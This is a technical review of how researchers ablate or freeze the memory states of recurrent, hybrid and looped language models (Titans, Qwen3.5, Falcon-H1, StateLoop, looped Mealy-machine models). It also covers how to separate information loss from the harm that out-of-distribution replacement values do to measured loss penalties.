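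A freeze can also show how the damage develops over time. *TIMA* (2026) gives an AI agent a memory module that keeps training on a stream of material, block by block. In a control experiment, the module learned from the first block and was then frozen. Accuracy dropped sharply at the second block and then stayed level, while the version that kept updating declined only mildly. Accuracy would have kept falling if the frozen memory had become outdated gradually, so the sudden drop suggests that the memory fitted the first block and was about equally unhelpful for all the later ones.

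There is less evidence about Titans, a Google design that combines attention with a memory trained at test time. The ablations in *Titans* (2025) change one design choice at a time. Every choice helped, and the forgetting mechanism helped most. But these tests compare designs rather than measure what a trained Titans model loses when its memory stops updating. Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri point out in *Titans Revisited* (2025) that the original work did not isolate the contribution of test-time updates.

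Di Nepi and colleagues' small reimplementation of Titans filled in hidden words correctly 5.5% of the time with the memory and 5.2% without it. They also tried the reverse of a freeze, training only the memory on new articles while the rest of the network stayed fixed. Over 50 passes through the data, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place. They suggest that the fixed network's keys and values no longer matched the memory as it changed. Because accuracy was so low, both results are weak evidence of how a capable Titans model would behave.

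### Disabling the recurrent path of a hybrid

Borobia and colleagues found large penalties in hybrid models, even though attention gives these models a second route for information from earlier text and so might make the recurrent path matter less. The table gives their losses on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and their accuracy on benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the ending that best continues a short passage. Both offer four options, so guessing scores 25%.

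| Model | Condition | Loss | Penalty | MMLU | HellaSwag | Mean of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Intact | 2.03 | – | 48.9% | 51.6% | 47.6% |
| | Recurrent layers off | 12.50 | 10.47 | 25.0% | 26.8% | 20.2% |
| | Attention layers off | 6.44 | 4.41 | 21.4% | 34.1% | 21.0% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Intact | 1.73 | – | 56.8% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| | Mamba-2 paths off | 5.69 | 3.96 | 22.4% | 26.5% | 19.8% |
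| | Attention paths off | 2.88 | 1.15 | 22.8% | 36.9% | 20.8% |

In both models, removing the recurrent path raises the loss more than removing attention. The benchmark averages do not show this difference because every damaged model scores about as well as guessing. Removing 18 random layers from Qwen3.5 gave an average accuracy of 19.9%, and removing six gave 20.6%, almost the same as removing the recurrent or the attention layers.

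HellaSwag is an exception. Both models still score well above chance on it without attention, but barely above chance without recurrence. HellaSwag scores and the loss agree here, which is unsurprising because the model answers by assigning probabilities to continuations of ordinary text, and this is close to what the loss measures.

The penalty of 10.47 nats for Qwen3.5 includes the effect of removing the layers' feed-forward networks, and a single layer may be responsible for most of it. The one random trial that removed the first layer reached a loss of 12.23 nats with only six layers removed, close to the 12.50 nats with all 18 recurrent layers removed. The trials that kept the first layer averaged at most 5.86 nats.

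In measurements inside the network, the first layer changes the vector passing through it by about twice the vector's length, while the other layers change it by about half its length on average. This helps explain why the first layer matters so much, since later layers receive a very different input without it. The penalty shows that Qwen3.5 can't run without its first layer, which happens to be recurrent, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole penalty to memory.

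The test on Falcon-H1 isolates the Mamba-2 path better, because a block that loses this path keeps its feed-forward network and its attention. The effect depended strongly on depth. Removing the Mamba-2 paths from the first third of the blocks lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 51.2% to 27.4%, nearly as low as removing them from all blocks did. Removing them from the last third lowered it only to 48.5%. Removing attention from the first third gave 44.2%, and removing it from the last third gave 49.2%. On MMLU, removing either path from the first third brought accuracy close to chance.

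Early recurrent layers do not necessarily provide long-term memory. Chang and colleagues traced the loss increase in Mamba-3 to individual heads. In the 443-million-parameter model, setting λ to 1/2 in layer 3 raised the loss by 0.52 nats. Restoring the normal current-token term in only nine of that layer's 32 heads reduced this penalty to 0.007 nats. Across the model, 77 of the 91 heads of this type lose most of their content within two tokens. Setting λ to 1/2 in a single layer raised the loss by 0.99 nats in the smallest of the four models and by 0.26 nats in the largest.

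They also trained 187-million-parameter models to study these short-memory heads, which mainly pass on the previous token. Removing the previous token's contribution from the heads in three early layers, one layer at a time, raised the loss by 0.10 to 0.13 nats in total, while random changes of the same size raised it by about 0.04. A recurrent path can therefore be important because it passes the previous token to later layers. An experiment that removes the whole path measures this effect together with that of any memory of earlier pages.

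Zeroing a recurrent path removes its memory, but it also removes the current token's contribution and gives later layers inputs that did not occur in training. The frozen TTT-Linear models give a rough idea of how large these other effects are. They have no attention, so the frozen state was their main route for carrying text forward, and freezing it raised the loss by about 1.5 nats. Falcon-H1 kept all of its attention, yet its loss rose by 3.96 nats when its Mamba-2 paths were zeroed. The models and texts differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but losing memory alone seems unlikely to cause a larger penalty in the model that still has attention as a second memory.

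*An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA--SSM Hybrid Language Model* (2026) reports a different test, in which the model was retrained without a path. Variants without the state-space path had the worst perplexity, while variants without attention came close to the full hybrid. The direction agrees with the results of Borobia and colleagues, but the experiment used one training run per variant and models of unequal size.

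### A recurrent path that contributes almost nothing

The converted Transformers that Benfeghoul and colleagues tested gave the opposite result. Mistral-7B did as well without its linear attention as with it. So did a version of Llama3.1-8B released by the inventors of the conversion method, scoring 71.1% with both paths and 71.5% with the window alone.

The result for the converted Llama3-8B is less clear-cut. Its average over six benchmarks fell from 67.6% to 66.1% without linear attention, mostly because HellaSwag accuracy fell from 71.6% to 65.1%. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so a 6.5-point drop is far too large to be chance. This model does use its recurrent state for something, although the effect on the average is small.

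The benchmarks also limit what the test can show, because all six used prompts without worked examples, and many of those prompts are short. If a question and its answer fit within the 64-token attention window, the linear attention receives nothing, and switching it off can't change the answer. A passage and ending from HellaSwag can exceed that length, which may be why the effect appeared there. MMLU questions with their four options are often longer still, and on MMLU the converted Llama3-8B scored 48.8%, compared with 63.9% before conversion. On PIQA, which has short questions about everyday physical tasks, conversion did not lower the score. This pattern would fit a model that lost access to text beyond the window and never learned to use its state instead. A test on long documents, scored by position, would test this explanation better than more short questions.

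Linear attention alone scored no better than no attention at all, but this result is also hard to interpret because the linear attention had only covered tokens more than 64 positions back. If that restriction stayed in place during the test, the model had no access to the most recent text, which would include all of a short question.

Benfeghoul and colleagues found a likely cause in the training procedure. The conversion trains the sum of the two paths to imitate the original attention, and the window can do most of that by itself. When they trained the linear attention in Mistral-7B to imitate the original output without the window, it reached 47.2% on its own before any further fine-tuning, compared with 35.4% when it was trained as part of the sum. They therefore propose switching off the window at random during training, so that the model has to use both paths.

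Models trained from scratch can have the same problem. In some of Hutchins and colleagues' training runs, the model completely stopped using its recurrent state and never recovered. They avoided this by initializing the weights to small non-zero values and, in one type of gate, adding an initial bias towards keeping the existing state.

Researchers sometimes look for an unused state by measuring the module's output instead of the model's accuracy. Dokme and Heck did this for their small Mamba module, which controls how strongly a fine-tuning adapter acts on each token. Removing the module's memory of earlier tokens changed its output by more than half, but the memory's benefit for the task was often much smaller. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, their adapter scored 56.4 out of 100 on a Qwen model and 62.3 on a Llama model, while a rival adapter without memory scored 55.6 and 61.4.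 The gap was larger on a Gemma model, at 63.7 against 59.4.

The gaps don't measure the effect of the state alone, because the two adapters also differ in other ways and were trained separately. They still show that a large change within a module can accompany a small change in results. The module's average adapter strengths were almost the same for relevant and irrelevant paragraphs, differing by at most 0.002, so the state did not help the adapter tell the two apart.

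### Exact recall and the manner of answering

Mean loss and average accuracy combine many abilities, so tests of single abilities show more clearly what attention and recurrence each contribute in hybrid models.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid a sentence in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text and asked three hybrid models to find it: RecurrentGemma with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and the much larger Jamba-Mini. With all attention heads disabled, accuracy fell to 0% in each model. In the main version of the experiment, attention worked normally while the model read the prompt and was disabled only when the model began to answer. The recurrent state had therefore formed under normal conditions, but the models still couldn't retrieve the sentence from it. Giving the text and question twice, which helps purely recurrent models, did not help.

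Silencing every attention head disturbs all later layers, as Michalak and Abreu acknowledge, so some of the failure could come from general damage. They offer two results against this explanation. Removing all attention from Jamba-Mini lowered its score by only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, although it lowered its MMLU score by about 42. The small GLUE loss would be weaker evidence if the intact model was already close to guessing on some of those tasks. The second, more specific result comes from the smaller RecurrentGemma. Blocking attention only to the hidden sentence during the answer lowered the score from 50.3% to 3.7%, while blocking attention to everything except that sentence raised it to 85.7%. The model evidently reads the sentence directly through attention when it answers.

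Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, used a gentler intervention. They let the model read a context normally, then discarded either its recurrent state or its stored keys and values before the question began. They counted the short convolutions' memory as part of the recurrent state. Both paths worked normally from then on. The table shows the share of correct answers in two of their models.

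| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: intact | Without the state | Without keys and values | Falcon-H1-3B: intact | Without the state | Without keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a word in a small dictionary | 100% | 89% | 0% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Name the item at a given place in a list | 100% | 98% | 0% | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Answer in the language the context demands | 97% | 1% | 70% | 94% | 1% | 79% |
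| Answer in the style of a described persona | 69% | 14% | 49% | 71% | 6% | 28% |

Both models lost exact recall completely without the context's keys and values. Without its recurrent state, they mostly kept exact recall but stopped following instructions about how to answer, although the information was still available through attention. Qwen3.5-9B could name the requested language in English 90% of the time without the state, but gave the name in that language only 5% of the time.

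A software fault can also produce a row of zeros like those for dictionary lookup. Many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only when tokens arrive one at a time. If the whole question arrives at once, the code ignores the saved state and starts from zero without an error message. Afendulev and colleagues found this in one model, where restoring the state changed the outputs by exactly 0.0000. When they fed in the question one token at a time, the largest change was 12.1. They checked every model for this fault before recording results. In the table, the 70% and 79% for language also confirm that the state reached the network.

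The split between the state and attention is clearer in some hybrids than in others. Kimi-Linear, with 48 billion parameters, followed the language instruction 77% of the time from the state alone and never from attention alone. Falcon-H1-34B followed it 41% of the time from the state alone and 25% from attention alone. On the persona task, it did better from attention alone (33%) than from the state alone (18%). Falcon-H1's parallel paths may allow more overlap, though Falcon-H1-3B has the same design and shows a clear split.

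Michalak and Abreu's experiment shows that retrieval requires attention, but removing attention cannot establish their conclusion that recurrent layers contribute nothing, since retrieval may require both. When Afendulev and colleagues discarded only the state, Falcon-H1-3B's accuracy on dictionary lookup fell from 100% to 64%. Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar combination of a full attention memory and an empty state. But Zeng and colleagues found that the output of a recurrent block in Qwen3.5-9B determines which entry the later attention layers look up. Recurrent layers can therefore help with retrieval by forming the query, even if the answer itself comes through attention.

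Recurrent states can support exact recall. The pure Mamba-2 models that Yarden and colleagues studied returned phone numbers almost perfectly once the step sizes at those tokens were high enough. The size of the state is unlikely to explain why the hybrids fail, since they couldn't recall items from it even when the lists were very short. More plausibly, attention handles exact recall from early in training, so the recurrent layers are under little pressure to learn it.

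A hybrid's recurrent state seems to preserve the subject of a list better than its exact members. Afendulev and colleagues gave the models lists such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream" and asked whether a related but absent word, such as "sleep", had been in the list. With only the recurrent state from the context, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes for 87% of related words, compared with 10% of unrelated words. It also recognised 98% of the words that were in the list. With only the keys and values, it never wrongly accepted a related word, but it missed 29% of the words that were present. Retaining the subject would help a model predict ordinary text far more often than it would help answer a question about one word.

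## What has been found in models that loop over their own layers?

Freezing a state in a looped model removes the results of later passes but none of the text, so the loss penalty measures how much the model gains by continuing to compute. The penalty could be large even if the frozen state retained all the information in the text.

In a plain looped model, freezing the state ends the loop early, which changes several things at once. Dau and colleagues developed a set of controls, the Depth Control Protocol, to separate these changes. Two studies from October 2026 kept the loop running. Song and colleagues froze StateLoop's second state while the main one kept changing. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, froze single token positions while the others continued.

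### A second state alongside the loop

In StateLoop, each token has a second vector S, which starts at zero. After pass k, the model normalizes the output of its Transformer layers and projects it to a candidate P_k. It then mixes the candidate with the old state, separately in each channel:

S_k = g_k S_(k−1) + (1 − g_k) P_k, with g_k = e^(−λΔ_k)

Training sets a rate λ for each channel, and the model computes the step size Δ_k from the output of the current pass. At the start of training, the slowest channel replaces 0.3% of its content per pass and the fastest replaces 70%. Some channels therefore begin by storing information for the whole loop, while others mostly hold content from the latest pass. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (Hegazy, Alanwar and Elhoushi, 2026) applies a similar gate to the main state.

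The model then projects the state and adds the result to the output of pass k. The sum is the input to the next pass. After the last pass, a separate projection of the state feeds the prediction. With seven passes, the model reads the state six times as feedback and once for the prediction.

Song and colleagues tested a model with 410 million parameters and seven passes on held-out text from the Pile, a large mixed collection. The typical size of the state's values changes from pass to pass, so an old state would be on the wrong scale in a later pass even if its content were still useful. To correct for this, they ran the intact model on a separate sample and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every channel after every pass. When they reused a value s from pass i after pass j, they first converted it to

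ŝ = μ_j + (σ_j / σ_i)(s − μ_i)

Suppose a channel has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.5 after pass 3, and mean 1.0 and standard deviation 2.0 after pass 4. A token with the value 0.7 after pass 3 is one standard deviation above the mean, so its calibrated value is 3.0, which is one standard deviation above the pass 4 mean. Calibration preserves which tokens are high and which are low in a channel, but it doesn't correct the relations between channels, and it can't make an old state fit what the layers are computing now.

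The table shows the results for this model and for two others that the researchers trained from scratch.

| Condition | Perplexity | Change in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 9.04 | – |
| S_4 replaced once by the calibrated S_3 | 9.08 | +0.004 |
| State frozen at S_3 for all later passes | 18.41 | +0.711 |
| New model with the state reset to zero before every update | 9.25 | +0.023 |
| New model with no second state | 9.34 | +0.033 |

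The single replacement removes only the update from pass 4. Passes 5 to 7 then write to the state as usual, and the main stream still carries the output of pass 4 forward. The freeze removes all four remaining updates. If removing each of them had added as much loss as removing the first, the freeze would have added about 0.02 nats, but it added 0.71. Later updates account for some of this difference, since replacing S_6 or S_7 once did more harm than replacing an early state. Later updates may also make up for a single missed one, which they can't do when the freeze removes them too.

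The freeze penalty is about 31 times the loss difference in the reset experiment, but the whole factor can't be attributed to retraining, because the two experiments also remove different passes from the state. When the model makes its prediction, the reset state contains only the newest pass, pass 7, while the frozen state contains only passes 1 to 3. To measure the effect of retraining, an experimenter could reset the state in the full model without retraining it, or train a new model whose state always stops updating after pass 3.

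In the retrained comparisons, the second state lowers the loss by 0.033 nats. About 70% of this benefit disappears if the state can't carry anything from one pass to the next, and the other 30% comes from the extra computation within each pass. The benefit hardly depends on the exact update rule, since a version with a different kind of gate reached a perplexity of 9.09. But when the state replaced the direct connection between passes instead of supplementing it, perplexity was 9.44, worse than with no second state.

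Song and colleagues also found that StateLoop's advantage over a plain looped model grew from about 0.14 points of perplexity with three passes to 0.30 with seven. They suggest a lasting state is more useful in longer loops. However, they did not train the reset version at several loop lengths, so the extra computation within each pass could also account for some of the growth. Their freezing results come from one 410-million-parameter model, and they say the relation between the state and loop length still needs study in larger models.

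### Dividing the penalty among seven reads

In another test on the same trained model, Song and colleagues masked individual reads of the state. Because the effect of one read may depend on which others are masked, they ran all 2⁷ = 128 combinations of masked and unmasked reads and calculated each read's Shapley value.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the result of a joint effort among the participants. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. In this experiment, one can imagine masking the seven reads one after another in a random order and noting how much each step adds to the loss. A read's Shapley value is its average addition over all possible orders. If v(M) is the loss penalty with the set of reads M masked, and n is the number of reads,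 the value of read i is

φ_i = Σ_M [ |M|! (n − |M| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(M ∪ {i}) − v(M) ]

The sum runs over every set M that does not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the reads in M come before i.

Suppose there are only two reads, A and B. Masking A alone raises the loss by 0.1 nats, masking B alone raises it by 0.2, and masking both raises it by 0.9. Masking A therefore adds 0.1 if A is masked first and 0.7 if it is masked second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Masking B adds 0.2 or 0.8, so its value is 0.5. The Shapley values add up to the full 0.9, whereas the two single penalties add up to 0.3.

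In StateLoop, the six feedback reads account for 63.7% of the loss increase, an average of 10.6% each, and the final read accounts for 36.3%. The last three reads, after passes 5, 6 and 7, contribute the most. They also receive the most outdated state, which helps explain why the freeze raised the loss so much.

The percentages are shares of a total and don't show how large that total is. They also average over many combinations in which most of the reads are missing, so they partly reflect how the model behaves far from its normal operation.

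### A task in which every intermediate answer is known

The perplexity of a frozen model doesn't show what the frozen state was missing. Zhou and colleagues chose a task for which a simulator can supply the right answer at every step, including after an intervention. The model has to run a Mealy machine, a simple device with a small number of states. Each time the machine reads an input symbol, it moves to a new state and outputs a symbol, and its current state and the input determine both. For example, a machine might have these two rules:

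- In state A, reading 0 leads to state B and outputs 1.
- In state B, reading 0 leads to state C and outputs 0.

Starting in A and reading 0 twice, it passes through B and C and outputs 1 and then 0.

Each prompt contained a starting state, the machine's complete table of rules and a sequence of inputs (32 in the main tests). The machines had four, six or eight states. The researchers shuffled the rules and varied the symbols' names so that a model could not rely on fixed labels. For each input, the model had to give the new state and the output.

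The model applies a block of two layers over and over:

X_r = B(X_(r−1) + E), with X_0 = 0

Here X_r contains one vector per token after pass r, and E is the encoded prompt, which the model adds again before every pass. In the basic setup, the number of passes equals the number of inputs. The models learned to run the machine one step per pass, so the answer at position k first became correct after pass k.

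They first tested whether the vector at position 8, after pass 8, determines the steps that follow. They took two prompts with the same machine and the same later inputs but different early inputs, which left the machine in different states after position 8. They copied the vector from one run into the other and let the model continue. If the model computes from this vector, the rest of the run should follow the prompt that the vector came from.

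In 237 of 256 pairs of prompts, the two continuations differed and the test could distinguish them. In all 237, copying one vector from the other prompt's run made the model produce every state and output for 24 steps, at positions 9 to 32, as if it had read that prompt. Each position was measured after the pass that normally computes it. The result was the same in each of ten separately trained models. Copying a run's own vector back into it changed nothing.

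Zhou and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove that the vector contains only the machine's state. They also swapped vectors between runs in which the machine had reached the same state by different routes. After the swap, one group of models gave the correct next answer 95.2% of the time, compared with 100% without a swap.

*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) reports a larger effect of this kind in a looped model that follows a chain of relations from one entity to the next. The researchers replaced the vector at step 12 and measured the probability of the original entity at step 13. This probability was normally 0.745. It fell to 0.038 when the new vector represented a different entity at step 12, and to 0.344 when it represented the same entity but came from a different chain. The vectors seem to contain more than the current answer, or at least to depend on matching the rest of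 the run.

### Freezing a position when its answer appears

Some looped models save time by halting a position once it seems finished. The Universal Transformer copies a halted position's state unchanged into all later passes. Zhou and colleagues tested the earliest possible version of this, freezing the vector at position 1 from pass 1 onwards, the vector at position 2 from pass 2 onwards, and so on. The remaining positions kept updating and could still attend to the frozen ones.

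The researchers did this in models that had learned to keep their answers. Whether a model does so depends on how it is trained. When they trained models only on the last position, and always after the same number of passes, accuracy fell from 100% after 32 passes to 22.3% after 64. Training on one randomly chosen position per example kept it at 99.8%, and training on the last position with a varying number of passes kept it at 97.9%. The table gives the accuracy at the last position for these two better groups, averaged over three models each.

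| When each position freezes | Trained on random positions | Trained with varying numbers of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 99.9% |
| When its answer first becomes readable | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| One pass later | 80.2% | 20.2% |
| Two passes later | 99.8% | 87.2% |
| Four passes later | 100% | 99.8% |

Guessing a state and an output at random would give about 6% to 13%, depending on the machine, so with immediate freezing the models did no better than chance at the last position. Freezing after four passes did almost no harm. The averages for a one-pass delay combine very different results from individual models, with accuracy in the first group ranging from 57.8% to 100%.

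The frozen vectors contained the right answers. As a control, the researchers stored each answer outside the model as soon as it appeared and let the vectors change freely. The stored answers at the last position were correct in 100% of cases in the first group and 99.9% in the second.

The problem arises when later positions use the frozen vectors. Positions 1 and 2 stay correct, and position 3 is the first to fail. When the model computes position 3 in pass 3, the only difference from a normal run is that position 1 missed its update in pass 2, after its answer was already correct. In the models trained only on the last position, this one missed update reduced accuracy at position 3 to 68%. The errors then build up along the sequence. Freezing only the first eight positions was nearly as damaging, although the other 24 could update freely. In the models trained on random positions, this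 left accuracy at the last position at 12.9% at most.

Being able to read the answer from a position's state therefore doesn't mean that the state can be reused. A probe trained to read the answer from position 1 would find it after pass 1, and an experimenter might conclude that the position needed no further updates. But the rest of the network still depends on how that position's vector changes in later passes. Zhou and colleagues don't know why. Their model receives no information about a token's position or the number of the current pass, so the changing vectors may help it keep track of order and timing.

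Another experiment, using models trained on all positions at once, shows that the position receiving the information also has to be at the right stage. The researchers took a vector from position 16 after pass 16 and inserted it into another run.

- Inserted after pass 16, it made the next position follow the other prompt in 94.6% of pairs.
- Inserted after pass 20, it never did.
- Inserted after pass 20, with position 17 also returned to its own vector from pass 16, it succeeded in 94.6% of pairs again.

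The inserted vector was the same each time, so it failed in the second case because the state at position 17 had changed. A vector taken from position 16 after pass 20 did not help even with position 17 reset, although the model could read the correct answer from it in every case. Inserting it with the reset gave 26.3%, compared with 26.2% for resetting position 17 alone.

### The same freeze in small and large mazes

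Zhou and colleagues repeated the freezing test on a very different network, which Arpit Bansal and colleagues released in 2022. It solves mazes by applying the same layers to an image many times, and its training was designed to stop it from spoiling a finished solution. The researchers froze each pixel after the network's answer for it changed for the last time. They used 32 mazes of each size, and the table shows how many the network had solved after 120 iterations.

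| Intervention | 9 × 9 mazes | 33 × 33 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 19 |
| Freeze each pixel when its answer settles | 0 | 0 |
| Freeze it one iteration later | 3 | 0 |
| Freeze it two iterations later | 28 | 2 |
| Freeze it four iterations later | 32 | 18 |
| Freeze all pixels at iteration 30 | 32 | 0 |

The last row shows most clearly that the effect of freezing the state depends on how far the network has progressed by then. Freezing at iteration 30 has no effect on small mazes but prevents the same network from solving any large ones, because by that point it has solved every small maze and is still working on the large ones.

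A single loss penalty for a looped component is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter also reports when the freeze happened. StateLoop's penalty of 0.71 nats comes from a freeze after the third of seven passes, and a freeze after the sixth would remove only one update. As with token recurrence, repeating the freeze at several steps is safer, and in a looped model it also helps to plot easy and hard inputs separately.

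The maze test used a single trained network, and the large mazes were outside its training range. The main experiments used small models on one artificial task, and the freezing table includes only three models for each of the two training methods. Zhou and colleagues replaced whole vectors or held them fixed, so they can't tell which part of a vector later positions need.

### Freezing positions in looped language models

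Some evidence suggests that timing also matters on more ordinary tasks. In *SwiftLoop*, Zhao, Wan and Chen (2026) froze positions in looped language models to save computation. Most of their tests used LOTUS, which refines 150 internal vectors in six passes before answering a maths question. A frozen vector stopped updating, but the others could still attend to its stored keys and values.

Freezing a vector when it stops changing proved unreliable. When a vector's keys and values had barely changed in the latest pass, they later drifted beyond the researchers' tolerance in 58% of cases. Later drift also poorly predicted whether freezing would do harm. In 63% of the cases where substantial drift was still to come, freezing that one vector changed the model's preference between its top two answers by less than 1%.

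Zhao and colleagues therefore trained small predictors to choose when to freeze each vector. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the smallest LOTUS model scored 59.3% with all six passes and 56.6% when every vector stopped after three. It scored 58.8% with a predictor trained on the estimated effect on the answer, using an average of 1.8 passes per vector. In one of the larger models, stopping every vector after three passes cut accuracy from 70.7% to 39.9%, while using the corresponding predictor gave 71.1% with an average of 5.05 passes.

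The researchers had set the predictors to lose at most half a percentage point on a separate set of problems, so the small losses partly reflect that limit. The results still show that the state can be frozen at some moments without harm, and that these moments differ from one position to another.

Freezing the state is certain to be harmless if it has reached a fixed point, where another pass returns the same state, F(h) = h. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) looked for fixed points in four models by comparing each pass with the 128th. Huginn, Parcae and a looped version of Llama settled quickly, but Ouro never did. In those three, each layer in the loop had its own stable output, so the state went through the same cycle in every pass.

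Freezing late should therefore have very little effect on Huginn's performance, but the same may not hold for Ouro. Yet Zhao and colleagues could freeze prompt tokens early in both models. On HellaSwag, Huginn's accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the original with 12.4 passes per token instead of 32, and Ouro did as well as before with 2.0 instead of 4. Ouro's state keeps changing, but the later changes in the prompt tokens evidently matter little for choosing the ending of a short passage. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) found that Ouro also rebuilds content in every pass, so an intervention that deletes something has to continue through all the remaining passes.

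## How much of the penalty comes from conditions the network never trained on?

A loss penalty combines two effects, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information, and it is the only part of the penalty that reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing is the harm done by misleading values, which according to Li and Janson can take two forms. The value may be a normal one that belongs to a different input, so the model processes the text as if it were that other input. Or the value may conflict with what the rest of the network has computed, so later layers receive a combination that never occurred in training, which is a distribution shift.

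A frozen state carries both risks. It was normal at step t0, but a thousand tokens later the network combines it with queries and attention memories from new text.

### Zero, mean, resampled and optimal replacement

To remove everything a component knows about the input, researchers usually replace its output with one of these values.

| Replacement | Value | How it can mislead later layers |
|---|---|---|
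| Zero | 0 | The component may never output anything close to 0 |
| Mean | The average output over many inputs | An average of normal values need not be a normal value |
| Resampled | The output on a randomly chosen other input | It describes the wrong input |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the lowest average loss | As little as any constant can |

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) explains that in a network with a residual stream, setting a component's output to zero has the same effect as deleting the component. Setting the output to its mean has the same effect as replacing the component with a fixed bias. Either change can give later layers an unfamiliar input. If a component's output is always close to 5, a zero is a strong and unfamiliar signal. If the output is +1 for questions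 and −1 for statements, the mean is 0, a value the component never produces.

Li and Janson's optimal ablation looks for the least harmful constant. Let g(a) be the average loss over all inputs when the component's value is a. The optimal constant is

a* = argmin_a g(a)

No method that removes all information about the input can have a lower penalty than the constant that minimizes g. Zero and the mean are also constants, so their losses can't be below the minimum of g. Resampling draws a at random, independently of the input, so its expected loss is an average of g over the draws, which can't be below the minimum either. The argument depends on that independence, because a replacement that varies with the input could reach a lower loss by using a value suited to each text.

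In the earlier example with documents about rivers and markets, the neutral state is the optimal constant and gives a penalty of 0.193 nats. Holding the state at "rivers" in every document gives an average penalty of 0.416 nats, the same as using a state from a random document. The penalties differ even though all three replacements contain equally little information about the current document.

There is no formula for a* in a real network, so Li and Janson find it by gradient descent. They start from the mean, run the model on small batches with the component held at the current constant, and adjust the constant to lower the loss while keeping the network's weights fixed. They measure loss by how far the predictions move from those of the full model, but the same procedure works with the loss on the actual next token. The experimenter should then measure the penalty on fresh text, because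 the constant can overfit the text used to find it.

The penalty depends heavily on what replaces the component's output. Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on sentences that the model had to complete with the correct one of two names. The average penalty was 0.0584 with zeros, 0.0559 with resampled values, 0.0405 with means and 0.0035 with optimal constants. For the median component, the penalty with the optimal constant was 11% of the penalty with zeros and 33% of the penalty with the mean. Most of the penalty measured by the usual methods therefore came from spoofing.

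The proportions may be less extreme on ordinary text, because a constant fitted to one narrow task can supply information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Some spoofing may also remain, since every value of a component might convey some information to later layers.

### Fitting a constant to a recurrent state

An experimenter can hold a recurrent module's state at a constant matrix S* from step t0 onwards, fitting S* by gradient descent over many texts. The penalty then measures what the model gains from having any information about the text in that state. Comparing it with the penalty for freezing is useful, but the tests differ in several respects.

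A frozen state contains information about the text before t0, so Li and Janson's inequality does not cover it. Freezing can raise the loss less than substituting the optimal constant, as it does when the topic is already in the state and doesn't change. It can also raise the loss more, in which case the old state is worse for the model than a state with no information about the text, and at least the difference between the two penalties must come from misleading values.

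Freezing the state also leaves the module partly active, because its output still varies with the current query. Holding the output constant instead removes this variation too, so the penalty then reflects the contribution of the whole module.

Position matters more for a recurrent state than for Li and Janson's components. Their prompts were short, and in the test above they fitted a separate constant for each position. A recurrent state can change greatly between 50 tokens and 5,000, and fitting a separate constant matrix for every position would be impractical. If one constant is used for all positions, some of the penalty may remain because that constant suits only part of the text.

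An experimenter can also fit a correction to the frozen state, such as one scale and one offset per channel, shared by all texts. StateLoop's calibrated freezing matches the usual mean and spread, which does not necessarily give the lowest loss. If a fitted correction lowered the penalty from 0.7 to 0.3 nats, at least 0.4 nats would have come from how later layers use the frozen state, because the correction adds no information about the particular text.

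### One gate, forced to zero and to one

The gated recurrent transformer, which Hegazy and colleagues published in August 2026, shows how much the choice of intervention can matter. In their large version, the text passes through one opening layer, six times through a shared block of five layers, and finally through five closing layers. After each pass, the model updates its state by

h_r = g_r h_(r−1) + (1 − g_r) o_r

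where o_r is the block's output and g_r is a gate between 0 and 1 for each number in the state. The researchers forced the whole gate to one extreme and then to the other.

| Gate | New state | Loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| As learned | A mixture of old state and block output | 2.68 | – |
| 1 everywhere | The old state, unchanged | 5.26 | 2.58 |
| 0 everywhere | The block's output alone | 12.03 | 9.35 |

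In Hegazy and colleagues' equation, setting the gate to zero leaves all six passes running, each starting from the result of the last, and removes only the part of the old state that the model normally keeps. They call this run "no-recurrence" and take its loss as evidence that the repeated passes are needed, but the loss can't show that because the passes still happen. Setting the gate to one does remove recurrence. It freezes the state before the first pass, and the resulting loss matches that of a model that skips the loop altogether.

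Uniform guessing over this model's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.82 nats, so the loss of 12.03 is 1.2 nats worse than guessing. Missing information can't explain that difference, so at least 1.2 nats must come from confident predictions of wrong tokens. The true amount is probably much larger, because the block still has access to the text through the opening layer's output, which it receives at every pass.

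A gate of zero is also far outside the model's normal range. The average gate value is between 0.82 and 0.87, and fewer than one value in 10,000 is below 0.05. Setting the gate to zero moves the state all the way to the block's output in every pass, whereas in a normal run it moves about 18% of the way in the first pass and 7% in the sixth.

Freezing the state is closer to normal operation, since 20% to 29% of gate values are above 0.95 anyway. But freezing it at the start, which gives a penalty of 2.58 nats, sends the closing layers a state that has been through no passes. They never received one in training, where the number of passes varied at random from one to six. Freezing after the first pass gives a loss of 3.77, a penalty of 1.09 nats, and freezing after the second gives 3.14, a penalty of 0.46. These two penalties are easier to interpret than the 2.58 nats because the model trained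 on both conditions.

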